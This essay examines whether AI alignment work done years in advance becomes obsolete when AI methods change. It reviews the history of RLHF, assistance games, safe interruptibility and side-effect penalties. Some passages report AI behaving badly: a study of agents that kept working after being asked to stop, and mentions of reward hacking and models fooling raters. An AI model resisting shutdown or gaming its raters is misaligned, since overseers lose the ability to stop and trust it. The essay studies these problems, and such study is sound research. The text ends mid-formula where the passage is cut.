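# Obsolescence of alignment preparation made long before it is needed

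## What early alignment preparation is and why its age matters

Alignment preparation is the work that researchers do in advance to keep advanced artificial intelligence acting as its makers intend. It includes training techniques, datasets and written plans, and much of it is for systems that nobody can build yet. Starting early leaves more time to improve this work, but also more time for it to become obsolete. Suppose a team finishes a method for detecting deception by AI systems in 2026, and the first systems that could do great harm by deceiving people arrive in 2036. Other researchers have ten years to test the method, repair it and build on it. But in that time engineers may also stop building the kind of system it works on, leaving a well-tested method that no longer has a use.

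Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a safe advanced AI, and designed a framework for "Friendly AI", a system whose main goal would be to become friendlier to humanity. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) reports that he now considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. This is weak evidence that technological change makes early work obsolete, since people also disown early work when they change their minds for other reasons.

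### What people prepare, and for what

Early alignment preparation is for transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), gives some rough markers: the AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, has doubled the global rate of technological progress, or has made half of all people permanently unemployable. Ord picks this threshold because the upheaval would disrupt plans that mature later, so most need to produce results before it. The lead time of a piece of preparation is the number of years between doing it and needing it.

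Burden and colleagues define an AI system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be one person, an institution or humanity as a whole. One technique for aligning a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a person picks the best of several answers from the model, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones people pick. The recorded choices form a dataset, which another team can use years later to train or test a different model. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object that the person judges each answer before seeing its consequences, so the model cannot discover strategies its raters fail to appreciate. If Silver and Sutton are right, both the technique and the stored judgements lose value as models become more capable than their raters.

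Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is an example of a plan. It proposes training the model to be aligned and limiting the damage if that fails. The paper lists five assumptions behind this approach, the first being that developers will keep building leading systems by roughly today's methods. The evidence it gives for that assumption extends to 2030, though the researchers expect the assumption to hold for longer. They acknowledge that they would have to rethink the approach from the ground up if the field abandoned those methods.

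### When a new method counts as a paradigm shift

A paradigm here means the methods developers use to build and train the leading AI systems at a given time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, describes the current one. Developers train a transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models, to predict a vast body of human-made data. They then tune it in several further stages, some using reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), and freeze its parameters. When people use the model, it gets extra computing time for reasoning, documents to consult and tools to use.

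An evolution of the paradigm keeps this recipe and improves it. Genewein and colleagues give as examples a near-unlimited working memory, learning that continues after release, and training for sound decisions in interactive settings. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as entirely new architectures or optimisation procedures. Hardware that imitates spiking neurons or pretraining by reinforcement instead of prediction might bring about a shift. They expect shifts to come when improvements to the current paradigm reach their limit, and they think it nearly impossible to predict what a shift will look like.

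The distinction between an evolution and a new architecture is less clear than it sounds. The evolutions they discuss also include Mamba and S4, which handle long texts without the transformer's compute-intensive attention step and could fairly be called new architectures.

Since 2012 the leading systems have changed in roughly these ways:

- 2012: deep learning. Better hardware let researchers train neural networks with many layers, which went on to perform well at image recognition and much else.
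- Mid-2010s: game-playing agents. Systems that learned by reinforcement reached human level at most Atari games and beat a world champion at Go. Later they beat the champion team at the video game Dota 2.
- About 2020: large language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 learned by predicting text, and could then do sums, summarise or answer questions with no separate training for each.
- About 2022: chatbots trained on human feedback. Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, dates this stage to OpenAI's InstructGPT.
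- 2025: reasoning models. Labs added long runs of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code puzzles, and the models learned to write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before answering. The programmer Simon Willison, reviewing the year, found such models at every notable lab.
- 2025 to 2026: long-running agents. In April 2025 Silver and Sutton still described agents that operate a computer as prototypes. By late 2026 Genewein and colleagues could point to AI moving a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

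Taking deep learning as the starting point, none of the five changes that followed was a paradigm shift on the strictest reading. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan defines the paradigm by growth in computing power and data, the use of learning and search to exploit them, and algorithms that make this more efficient. That definition is broad enough to include GPT-3, AlphaGo (the program that beat the Go champion), tool use and agents.

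The recipe in *From AGI to ASI* is narrower and gives a count of one shift. AlphaGo was not a transformer trained to predict human text, so the arrival of large language models was a shift, while feedback training and written reasoning are stages of the same recipe and better agents are an evolution of it. Silver and Sutton's division of recent AI into eras of simulation, human data and experience would give two shifts. In 2025 they judged the third era to be imminent. Both are leading figures in reinforcement learning, the method they say is returning, and their chart of the field's effort is a sketch that isn't based on measurements. Karpathy uses the loosest standard. In his review, he puts "paradigm changes" in quotation marks and applies the term to anything that altered the landscape and stood out conceptually, so a new training stage is enough and all five count.

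Depending on the definition, the fourteen years contain zero, one, two or five shifts. The loosest definition gives one every 2.8 years, so a method developed ten years before it is needed would have to remain useful through three or four shifts. Under the strictest definition, there were no shifts. These figures are illustrative because they come from applying four definitions to a short list, and nobody has measured a rate.

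Neither extreme helps much in judging old safety work. A definition broad enough to cover both AlphaGo and GPT-3 makes it easy to say that the paradigm has continued, but a safety technique made for one of them could still be useless for the other. The loose count makes old work look more outdated than it is, because most of the changes it includes were additions to existing methods. Karpathy describes the 2025 stage as joining pretraining and human feedback in the recipe. Labs kept both, although the new stage used computing power that they had intended for pretraining.

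Replacement is the better test, and the list has one clear case of it. Silver and Sutton write that when language models arrived, the field "largely discarded" the reinforcement learning of the game-playing agents. But the method later came back, so preparation that looks obsolete can regain some of its value. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, their chart shows reinforcement learning peaking around AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, then dipping and recovering.

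### How long "long before" now is

The other half of the problem is how long the wait will be. Forecasts from 2026 differ on this by decades, and each predicts something different. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of a panel survey that included superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of prediction. Ord, who was already arguing about the right timing of safety work in 2014, offers a personal estimate.

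| Forecast | Made in | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | An AI researcher so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
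| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI: able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Commercial AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065 |

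The panel's dates assume that the milestone comes this century, so they are earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. The panel gave that assumption an 80% chance, with a median date of 2050, which implies only about a 40% chance of the milestone by 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. The panel was forecasting when most of its own members would agree that such a system exists, which may be later than when the system first exists.

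Differences in definition explain some of the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the panel's, but not two decades of it. If anything, the panel's milestone requires less skill, since AI must match the 90th percentile of professionals rather than surpass the top experts, though the panel also limits the cost. A better explanation is that the two groups had different evidence. The panel answered about six months before METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. There are signs that the panel was underestimating progress even then. Its three groups expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached three hours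 and six minutes.

The short forecast has its own weaknesses. It relies on METR's report more than on any other source, and the forecasters published in haste and warned of possible modelling errors. They infer from METR's figures that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under the most aggressive of their own models, the chance of that much acceleration by November was under 4%. A miss that large is a reason both to shorten a forecast and to trust the forecasting model less. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Under either number, Mowshowitz's lesson for planning is that a plan is bad if it needs more time than this or would fail if the critical events came later.

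Lead times also change as forecasts change. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces the median date of one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 at the end of 2022. The two oldest figures are reconstructed from a different forecast, and the milestone varied a little. Someone who shared those views and began a safety project in 2018 would have expected it to be needed in about half a century, but by the end of 2022 would have expected it to be needed in about five years. Ord cites a similar remark by Helen Toner about the whole debate, that ten to twenty years used to count as a short timeline and is now the view of many who defend long ones.

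Counted from the end of 2026, new preparation has a lead time of about one year on the AI Futures Project's view, twelve on Ord's median and twenty-four on the panel's. At the loosest historical pace, one change of method every 2.8 years, twelve years would bring four changes and twenty-four would bring eight or nine, while a single year would more likely than not bring none. Ord reaches much the same view of the twelve-year case from a different argument. Nine years before the essay there were no transformers or large language models, so AI that arrives in 2035 could well rest on different core technologies. Ord therefore advises less enthusiasm for approaches that fit the specifics of today's world.

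All of this assumes the old pace of progress, which METR found to be changing. If Anthropic now makes about two years of progress in one, safety work done a year early may face more than a year's worth of change at the old pace. No one has yet measured whether methods are replaced faster when overall progress speeds up.

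## How a change in AI methods makes safety work obsolete

A new method harms a piece of safety work only if the work relied on whatever changed. Every technique, dataset or plan rests on assumptions about how developers build and use AI, and its makers seldom write all of them down. A filter that scans a chatbot's answers for dangerous instructions, for example, assumes that the chatbot answers in text. When an assumption fails, the work can become obsolete in four ways:

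- Its problem may disappear. It was once unclear how anyone would teach an AI system human values, but according to the news site Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, models now pick up an understanding of them from human writing, which leaves less for trial-and-error methods to do.
- Its problem may remain while its solution stops applying. Safety tests before release assume that the model will not change afterwards, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026), in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, warns that they fail if it goes on learning.
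- Its solution may still work, but less well, as human feedback does when a model's answers become harder for people to judge.
- Something better or cheaper may overtake it. A hand-written set of test conversations is worth less once an automated auditor such as Petri can invent and hold new ones.

The loss is more serious when the problem remains but the solution has stopped applying, because people may rely on protection they no longer have. If the problem has gone, researchers have wasted some effort but nobody is in danger. A gradual decline is harder to notice because the method never visibly breaks. A method can be overtaken even if AI systems stay the same, because its failed assumption was that nobody would find a better tool.

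### Gauthier's paradigmatic gap

In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Gauthier returned from an AI safety workshop with doubts about the usual argument for starting early. That argument, which Gauthier called the "technical gap", is that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe and finding out may take decades, so the work must begin now. The doubts concerned research on systems somewhat more powerful than those of the day, including research into how to specify rewards, avoid side effects and keep a system under control. Some researchers did this work in grid worlds, tiny simulated boards on which an agent moves from square to square. They reasoned that an algorithm that misbehaved even there was unlikely to behave safely in the real world.

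Gauthier replied that there was also a "paradigmatic gap" between the research and the arrival of superintelligence. Engineers might change how they build AI or people might change how they use it, and solutions "fatally attached" to the old methods would then be useless.

The main support for this was an analogy with horse manure in 1890s New York, which had more than 100,000 working horses. The manure blew about as dust in dry weather, ran through the streets in wet weather and attracted flies that spread typhoid. The city could hardly cut back on horses without stalling its growth, so people tried to manage the waste. Sweepers cleared paths for pedestrians, carters took manure to special blocks, and factories turned dead horses into glue and fertiliser. Then electric trolleys and motor vehicles replaced the horses, which ended the manure problem.

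Gauthier drew two conclusions about AI. Today's methods may lead researchers to work on problems that will not exist when dangerous systems arrive, as happened with horse manure. Even if a problem persists, today's solutions may no longer work. Cars hurt people, as runaway horses did, but the airbags and stop lights that now save lives look nothing like the old remedies. Gauthier advised people to ask whether their work would still matter and still succeed if any of their less certain assumptions failed, and to consider spreading effort over several possible futures, but did not conclude that they should stop preparing.

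In Gauthier's analogy, collisions are the problem that survived the switch from horses to cars. Gauthier is right about airbags, but stop lights are a poor example, because London put up a traffic signal outside Parliament in 1868 for horse-drawn traffic. Making one stream of vehicles wait while another crosses works for both carriages and cars. Ways to restrain a frightened horse, however, disappeared when cars replaced horses. The analogy therefore supports a narrower claim than Gauthier's, that solutions disappear if they depend on the part that engineers replace.

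Clearing manure from city streets was also worthwhile while horses were still in use. Motor vehicles took decades to replace them, and a city that left its streets dirty in the meantime would have had flies and typhoid. Safety work that protects people from today's models is worthwhile for the same reason, even if none of it lasts.

A single example also cannot show how often such shifts happen, and Gauthier admitted that their probability is hard to quantify. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* makes a similar comparison but draws a milder conclusion: at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. That would favour preparing for the next stage of AI but not for later ones.

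### Gauthier's nine assumptions in late 2026

Gauthier also listed nine assumptions that were central to machine learning in 2018 and expected most of them to be obsolete "within decades". Eight years later, they can be compared with current practice, although leading companies keep part of their recipes secret. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's system card for the model of that name, describes the training data as a "proprietary mix". *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives a much fuller account of six models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which are strong for open models but not the best in the world. The middle column of the table describes these six models.

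| Assumption in 2018 | Practice in late 2026 | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train a system first and deploy it afterwards | Training ends before release | Yes |
| Agents learn by reinforcement in a Markov decision process: at each step the agent acts, and the result depends only on the current state and the action | The model acts step by step in a test environment, a checker scores the outcome, and training favours what worked | Yes, if the state includes the whole record so far |
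| Data are stationary: each example is an independent draw from a source that does not change | The team changed the data mix from stage to stage, and under reinforcement the data change with the model's own behaviour | Partly |
| Agents choose from a discrete set of actions | The model picks one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, from about 250,000 in the larger models | Yes |
| The designer specifies in advance what each action does | The model uses terminals and search engines, and its training data contain 747,000 different tool definitions | No |
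| Systems learn by gradients, making many small adjustments that reduce error | All six models use AdamW, a standard gradient method | Yes |
| Models are parametric: they have a fixed number of adjustable values | The largest has 379 billion | Yes |
| Systems optimise separate tasks or objectives | Each reinforcement task has its own test of success | Yes |
| Learning and reasoning are forms of probabilistic inference | The model assigns a probability to every possible next token | Yes, read loosely |

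Seven of the nine held, one held in part and one failed. Some of these verdicts are debatable. For example, leading language models are not built around probabilistic inference if Gauthier meant explicit reasoning about the probability of hypotheses. But the result does not seem limited to the K2 models. Kimi K3 competes with the best proprietary systems, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), and its developers trained it in a similar way. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on that model, describes supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning to train nine specialist models, and then the transfer of their skills to a single model.

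The assumption failed because agents now work on real software, where designers cannot foresee every effect. When its terminal hung, one agent repeated the same useless action 819 times. During training, the K2 Team shuffled the names and descriptions of tools so that the model would read what each tool does instead of relying on memory.

Train-then-deploy looks the least secure of the seven that held. In November 2026 a team led by Jiajun Fan let an open model with 27 billion parameters study its own mistakes in mathematics and edit its own weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers, without using gradients. The model became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 new problems, as Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks the paper could mark a major turning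 point. The method is still experimental, and the edit targeted a narrow fault in which answers ran out of room before they were complete. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* predicts that methods of this kind, if they scale up, will have serious implications for alignment research that assumes frozen weights.

A model can also change after release in a less dramatic way, by writing notes for later copies of itself. *Prosaic Continual Learning* forecasts that such memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. The weights stay frozen, so Gauthier's assumption still literally holds, but it no longer justifies relying on safety tests from before release. Those tests give little information about a model that has since filled its memory with months of notes.

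Eight years is too short a time to refute a prediction about decades. A bigger problem is that the list omits the most important change. None of the nine assumptions is about the knowledge a system has before it starts learning to pursue goals. The game-playing agents of the 2010s began with little or no knowledge of human affairs, whereas language models are first trained on a large part of what people have written, and only then trained to act. A researcher in 2018 who had prepared for all nine assumptions to fail could still have been unprepared for this change.

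The list is also too coarse for some tools. Kimi K3's developers changed how each layer of the network draws on earlier layers, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. This change affects none of the nine assumptions, but a tool that traces information from layer to layer would probably need rebuilding.

Gauthier also wrote that specifying rewards for ever more capable systems would matter only if many of the listed assumptions held, including at least the four from reinforcement learning to designer-specified actions. One of those four has since failed and another has weakened, but developers still have to specify rewards, and the K2 Team still audited its models for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the intended task). The problem therefore depended on fewer assumptions than Gauthier thought.

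### Principles that outlast their proofs

Several reviewers of Gauthier's essay replied that safety research might still apply after a paradigm shift. Gauthier agreed about the most philosophical parts but was not convinced about the more practical work, and called it an open question. Two other reviewers suggested that safety research might itself cause the shift, for instance through the search for systems that resist deliberate attack. Gauthier accepted this possibility but thought much of that work could just as well be called better machine learning.

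The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a fuller case for transfer in 2022, using an example from physics. In 1918 Emmy Noether published a proof that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. For instance, total energy stays constant because the laws do not change over time. The proof covered only the kinds of system found in classical physics. When quantum mechanics replaced classical physics, the principle carried over, arguably in a simpler form, but the proof did not.

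Wentworth adds that such principles helped physicists find quantum mechanics by ruling out most of the possible laws. He also argues against skipping the current paradigm and looking for the next one directly, because without principles from the old framework there are too many candidates to search.

Wentworth tries to do the same with mathematical models of abstraction. One result, the Telephone Theorem, states that information passed over a long enough distance is either lost completely or preserved almost perfectly. He expects the definitions of "information" and "distance" to change but some version of the theorem to survive. He had seen a similar pattern at start-ups, where most code lasted about a year, but knowledge about users usually lasted longer, and occasionally so did a well-designed software library.

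In 2022, Wentworth expected the next AI paradigm in less than five years. By the loosest standard, it has already arrived with reasoning models and long-running agents. By the narrower definition in *From AGI to ASI*, developers are still using the same paradigm as in 2022.

Wentworth thinks that people can usually recognize a lasting result such as Noether's theorem in advance by asking themselves whether it will carry over and trusting their instincts. The main signs he can identify are simplicity and generality. But Galileo's rule for how motion looks to different observers, a counterexample from his own essay, is both simple and general. Physicists took it for granted before Einstein and then had to give it up. Noether's theorem is a convincing example partly because we now know that it survived.

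Wentworth suggested a more practical test to Chris Olah, whose team had studied the inner workings of image networks and then had to start again on language models. He advised Olah to look, at minimum, for principles and tools that work on both. Researchers can apply this test today without guessing which AI methods will come next.

A commenter disputed the example, writing that Olah's team had made rapid progress on language models, probably because skills and ideas had carried over. These ideas included the claims that networks contain "circuits", small groups of connected parts with a recognisable job, and that different networks develop similar circuits. Both accounts can be true, because the detailed findings about image networks were of little use for language models, but knowing what to look for remained useful. Whether the work counts as obsolete depends on whether it was funded to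 produce the findings or to train the team.

Another commenter applied the Telephone Theorem to research, with paradigm shifts in place of distance, and Wentworth found the idea promising. A principle might need adjusting in the first few shifts, but over enough of them it would either disappear or settle into a form that carries over almost perfectly. If so, a principle that has already survived several changes of method is more likely to last than a new one, however elegant.

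A third commenter objected that alignment research has to prevent a particular outcome as well as understand the world. Wentworth answered that only the hard parts need work in advance, and that understanding may be the hard part. That may be correct, but a principle doesn't protect anyone until someone turns it into a method that works on the AI systems in use at the time. Noether's principle needed a new proof in quantum mechanics, and a safety principle that survived a change in AI methods would likewise need new engineering, possibly in a hurry.

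Practical tools can outlast a change of method if they assume little about the system. A behavioural test needs only a system that takes inputs and gives outputs, and a limit on which files an AI may open needs only a program running on a computer, so neither depends on transformers. But a test that still runs can become uninformative. Questions that reliably expose flattery in a language model might predict nothing about a system that learned in another way.

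### The cost of relying on many assumptions

A commenter on *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* proposes asking whether the value of a line of research depends on being right about many things, or comes largely from discovering where it is wrong. Simple arithmetic shows why the number of things matters. Suppose that a technique needs five assumptions to hold until someone uses it, and that each has an 85% chance of doing so. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

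0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.85⁵ ≈ 44%.

Suppose a safety technique depends on several assumptions about AI methods, and each has an independent 85% chance of still being true when the technique is needed. The technique then has a 61% chance of surviving if it depends on three assumptions, and a 23% chance if it depends on nine. With five or more, it is more likely to fail than to survive, even though each assumption is fairly safe. The 85% is illustrative, and nobody has measured such a figure for safety work.

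Gauthier's list allows a rough comparison with real assumptions. A technique that relied on five of the nine, chosen at random, would have a 4 in 9 chance, again 44%, of avoiding the one clear failure. If the weakened assumption about stationary data also counts as a failure, the chance of avoiding both falls to 1 in 6. So most techniques can lose at least one assumption they rely on even when most of the assumptions hold.

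Real assumptions are not independent, because one paradigm shift can overturn several at once. Suppose that there is a 20% chance of a shift. Without one, each assumption holds with a probability of 95%; with one, the probability falls to 45%. Each assumption still has an 85% chance overall, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85. But the chance that all five hold is now

0.8 × 0.95⁵ + 0.2 × 0.45⁵ ≈ 62%.

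The technique's chances have improved because the assumptions now tend to fail together, and once one failure has ruined the technique, the other four make no difference. If all five assumptions always held or failed together, its chance would be the full 85%.

Correlation has the opposite effect for a whole field. Suppose researchers build five safeguards, each relying on a different one of the five assumptions, and any one safeguard would be enough.

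| Relation between the assumptions | One technique that needs all five survives | Five separate safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 44% | 0.008% |
| Linked by a possible paradigm shift | 62% | 1% |
| Always hold or fail together | 85% | 15% |

If the same shift in AI methods could undermine the assumptions behind every safeguard, the risk of losing them all rises from about 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 100. Five safeguards that all need written reasoning, or all need frozen weights, therefore give much less security than five independent ones. Adding a sixth that relies on something else may help more than improving any of the five.

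The 44% figure is too pessimistic for work whose parts are useful on their own, because it assumes that a single failure ruins the whole project. If a project has five parts of equal value, each relying on one assumption with an 85% chance of holding, then 85% of its value is expected to survive, whether or not the assumptions are linked. Researchers can sometimes keep the parts separate, for instance by publishing test scenarios separately from the software that runs them, so that a change in how models use tools does not make the scenarios useless along with the software.

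## What became of safety techniques developed since 2014

To find out how often safety work goes out of date, one has to follow a fixed set of techniques from their first papers to the present, including those that produced little, because reasoning about assumptions cannot show it. Eight lines of work that alignment researchers pursued between 2014 and 2020 make a usable set. Most began with agents that learned by trial and error in small simulated worlds, and all began before ChatGPT.

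### Learning from human preferences

Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a reward. It is unclear what formula would reward a good backflip, for example, but most people can say which of two attempts looks better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used these judgements to train agents on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games.

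Three processes ran at once. The agent practised, a person watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better of each, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices. The agent trained to earn as much predicted reward as it could. If the reward model gives two clips totals of r₁ and r₂, its predicted chance that the person will choose the first is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

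A clip that scores one point higher than another should be chosen over it about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices.

With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robotics tasks. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the agents did as well as ordinary training on some of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. But people had to keep giving feedback as the agent changed. When they gave it only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept volleys going endlessly.

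*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, applied the technique to language models 27 months after the 2017 paper, tuning a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. It kept the central idea but changed much of the rest of the method. Three of its eight authors had also worked on the 2017 paper.

| Part of the method | 2017: robots and Atari | 2019: GPT-2 |
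|---|---|---|
| What people compare | Two short video clips | Four passages of text |
| What the reward model learns from | People's choices | People's choices |
| Where the reward model starts | From scratch | From a copy of the language model, so that it can read |
| Where the agent starts | From scratch | From the language model itself |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | No | Yes |
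| Reinforcement algorithm | A2C and TRPO | PPO |
| Feedback during training | Necessary | Important for summaries, unnecessary for style |

The penalty was the main addition. The tuned model trains on

R = r − β ln(π/ρ),

where r is the reward model's score for an answer, π and ρ are the probabilities that the tuned and original models give to that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If tuning has made an answer ten times likelier, the model loses 2.3β. Without the penalty, it would drift into incoherent text that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues took this part from research by Jaques and colleagues on generating music and dialogue, so a safety technique needed help from outside safety research to work in its new setting.

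On stylistic tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model that people preferred to the original 86% of the time. Summarization took 60,000 comparisons, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences, perhaps because some raters checked for accuracy by looking for copied text.

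Reinforcement learning from human feedback took longer to reach commercial use. OpenAI published InstructGPT, which used the technique, in January 2022, four and a half years after the first paper, and released ChatGPT that November. Raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion, according to *What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) calls the technique a default ingredient in many language-model pipelines. Labs have kept using it, and have since added training stages that reward checkable answers.

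The core of the method assumes only that a person can compare two results and that the system can learn from a score. Both assumptions held for robots and for chatbots. It also helped that the method's developers helped choose what came next. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote both papers, pushed for the scaling that produced GPT-2 and GPT-3. *What just happened?* reports that he defended this partly as a way to get models strong enough to discuss human values and learn from feedback. A team with no influence over the next paradigm cannot expect its work to transfer as smoothly.

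Preference learning was also commercially useful, since it makes a raw language model much better at following instructions. *What just happened?* argues that someone trying only to advance AI capabilities would have done little differently in the resulting papers. So the technique has survived, but its value for safety is harder to judge, and a model can still earn a high score by fooling the person who rates it.

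### Assistance games

A year before the first preference-learning paper, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley proposed a more ambitious way for machines to learn what people want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what earns it. This gives the robot a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach. Researchers now often call this an assistance game.

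One of the paper's examples shows why teaching matters. The human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that saw this might infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, worth 0.04 less, the robot can infer that the human likes both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

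Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best joint plan is equivalent to solving a problem with a single decision-maker. That problem has one hidden state for each combination of situation and possible goal, so 100 situations and 20 goals give 2,000 states, which a computer can handle. But people have far more than 20 possible goals, and the paper's experiment used a robot navigating a small grid.

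Almost nine years passed before anyone scaled the approach up. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help a player build a house in Minecraft without being told the design. The house had more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, while earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. PPO, the algorithm that had worked for GPT-2, produced assistants that helped little or not at all. The team succeeded by extending AlphaZero, a system from the game-playing era. With their assistant, a simulated player needed 158 building actions instead of 200, and real players rated it nearly as helpful as a human expert.

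Laidlaw and colleagues outline how assistance games could replace human feedback in training language models, but their results come from Minecraft. Theorists are also still working on the framework. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game that come close to 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best achievable reward. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

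Assistance games went unused because they were impractical, not because AI methods changed. The assistant has to plan under enormous uncertainty and needs an accurate model of how people behave. In a sense, a simplified form did come into use, since Christiano and colleagues described preference learning as a special case of the game in which the human can only state preferences.

### Off switches, side effects and gridworlds

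*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examined how to keep a learning agent from treating its off switch as part of its task. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This lowers the average reward for going outside to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, an unintended result of the shutdowns.

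Some algorithms, including the standard method Q-learning, avoid this problem. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by assuming that the agent will take the best possible action next, whatever it actually does, so interruptions do not bias the estimates. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if a person imposed it, so the agent can learn to avoid interruptions unless its designers modify the algorithm. Orseau and Armstrong's proof for Q-learning requires a world with a finite number of situations and an agent that never stops exploring them.

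Developers train language models with different algorithms, such as PPO, which is a policy-gradient method. Leike, Martic and colleagues pointed out in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible as they stand, although a simple modification sometimes fixes them. The problem has also changed, because an agent built on a language model can read a request to stop but keep working, even if nobody interrupted it during training.

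In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents fail to comply with requests to stop. They inserted such requests into recordings of agents at work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks and in 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, where the worst, Qwen 3.8 27B, reached 11.7%. Some confirmed that the request was genuine but carried on, saying they had work to finish. When the models could no longer check requests, Qwen's failure rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. The check uses a digital signature, which Orseau and Armstrong had mentioned in passing ten years earlier. Researchers are still studying the problem Orseau and Armstrong worked on, but the pair's theorem does not solve it for these models.

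Side-effect penalties have adapted better. A robot whose only goal is to move a box may break a vase on the way, and these penalties are meant to discourage such damage. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures how easily an agent can reach a given state. A state that takes at least N steps to reach scores γᴺ, where γ is slightly below one. At γ = 0.9, a state three steps away scores 0.73. If the vase breaks and the agent can't restore it, every state with the vase intact scores zero. The agent loses reward for actions that lower these scores.

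A later method, attainable utility preservation, penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, identify three limits of it. Someone has to calculate the best achievable result for each of those goals, there is no principled way to set the size of the penalty, and nothing guarantees how often harm will occur. They keep the shape of the formula,

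penalty = Σ |qᵢ(action) − qᵢ(safe default)|,

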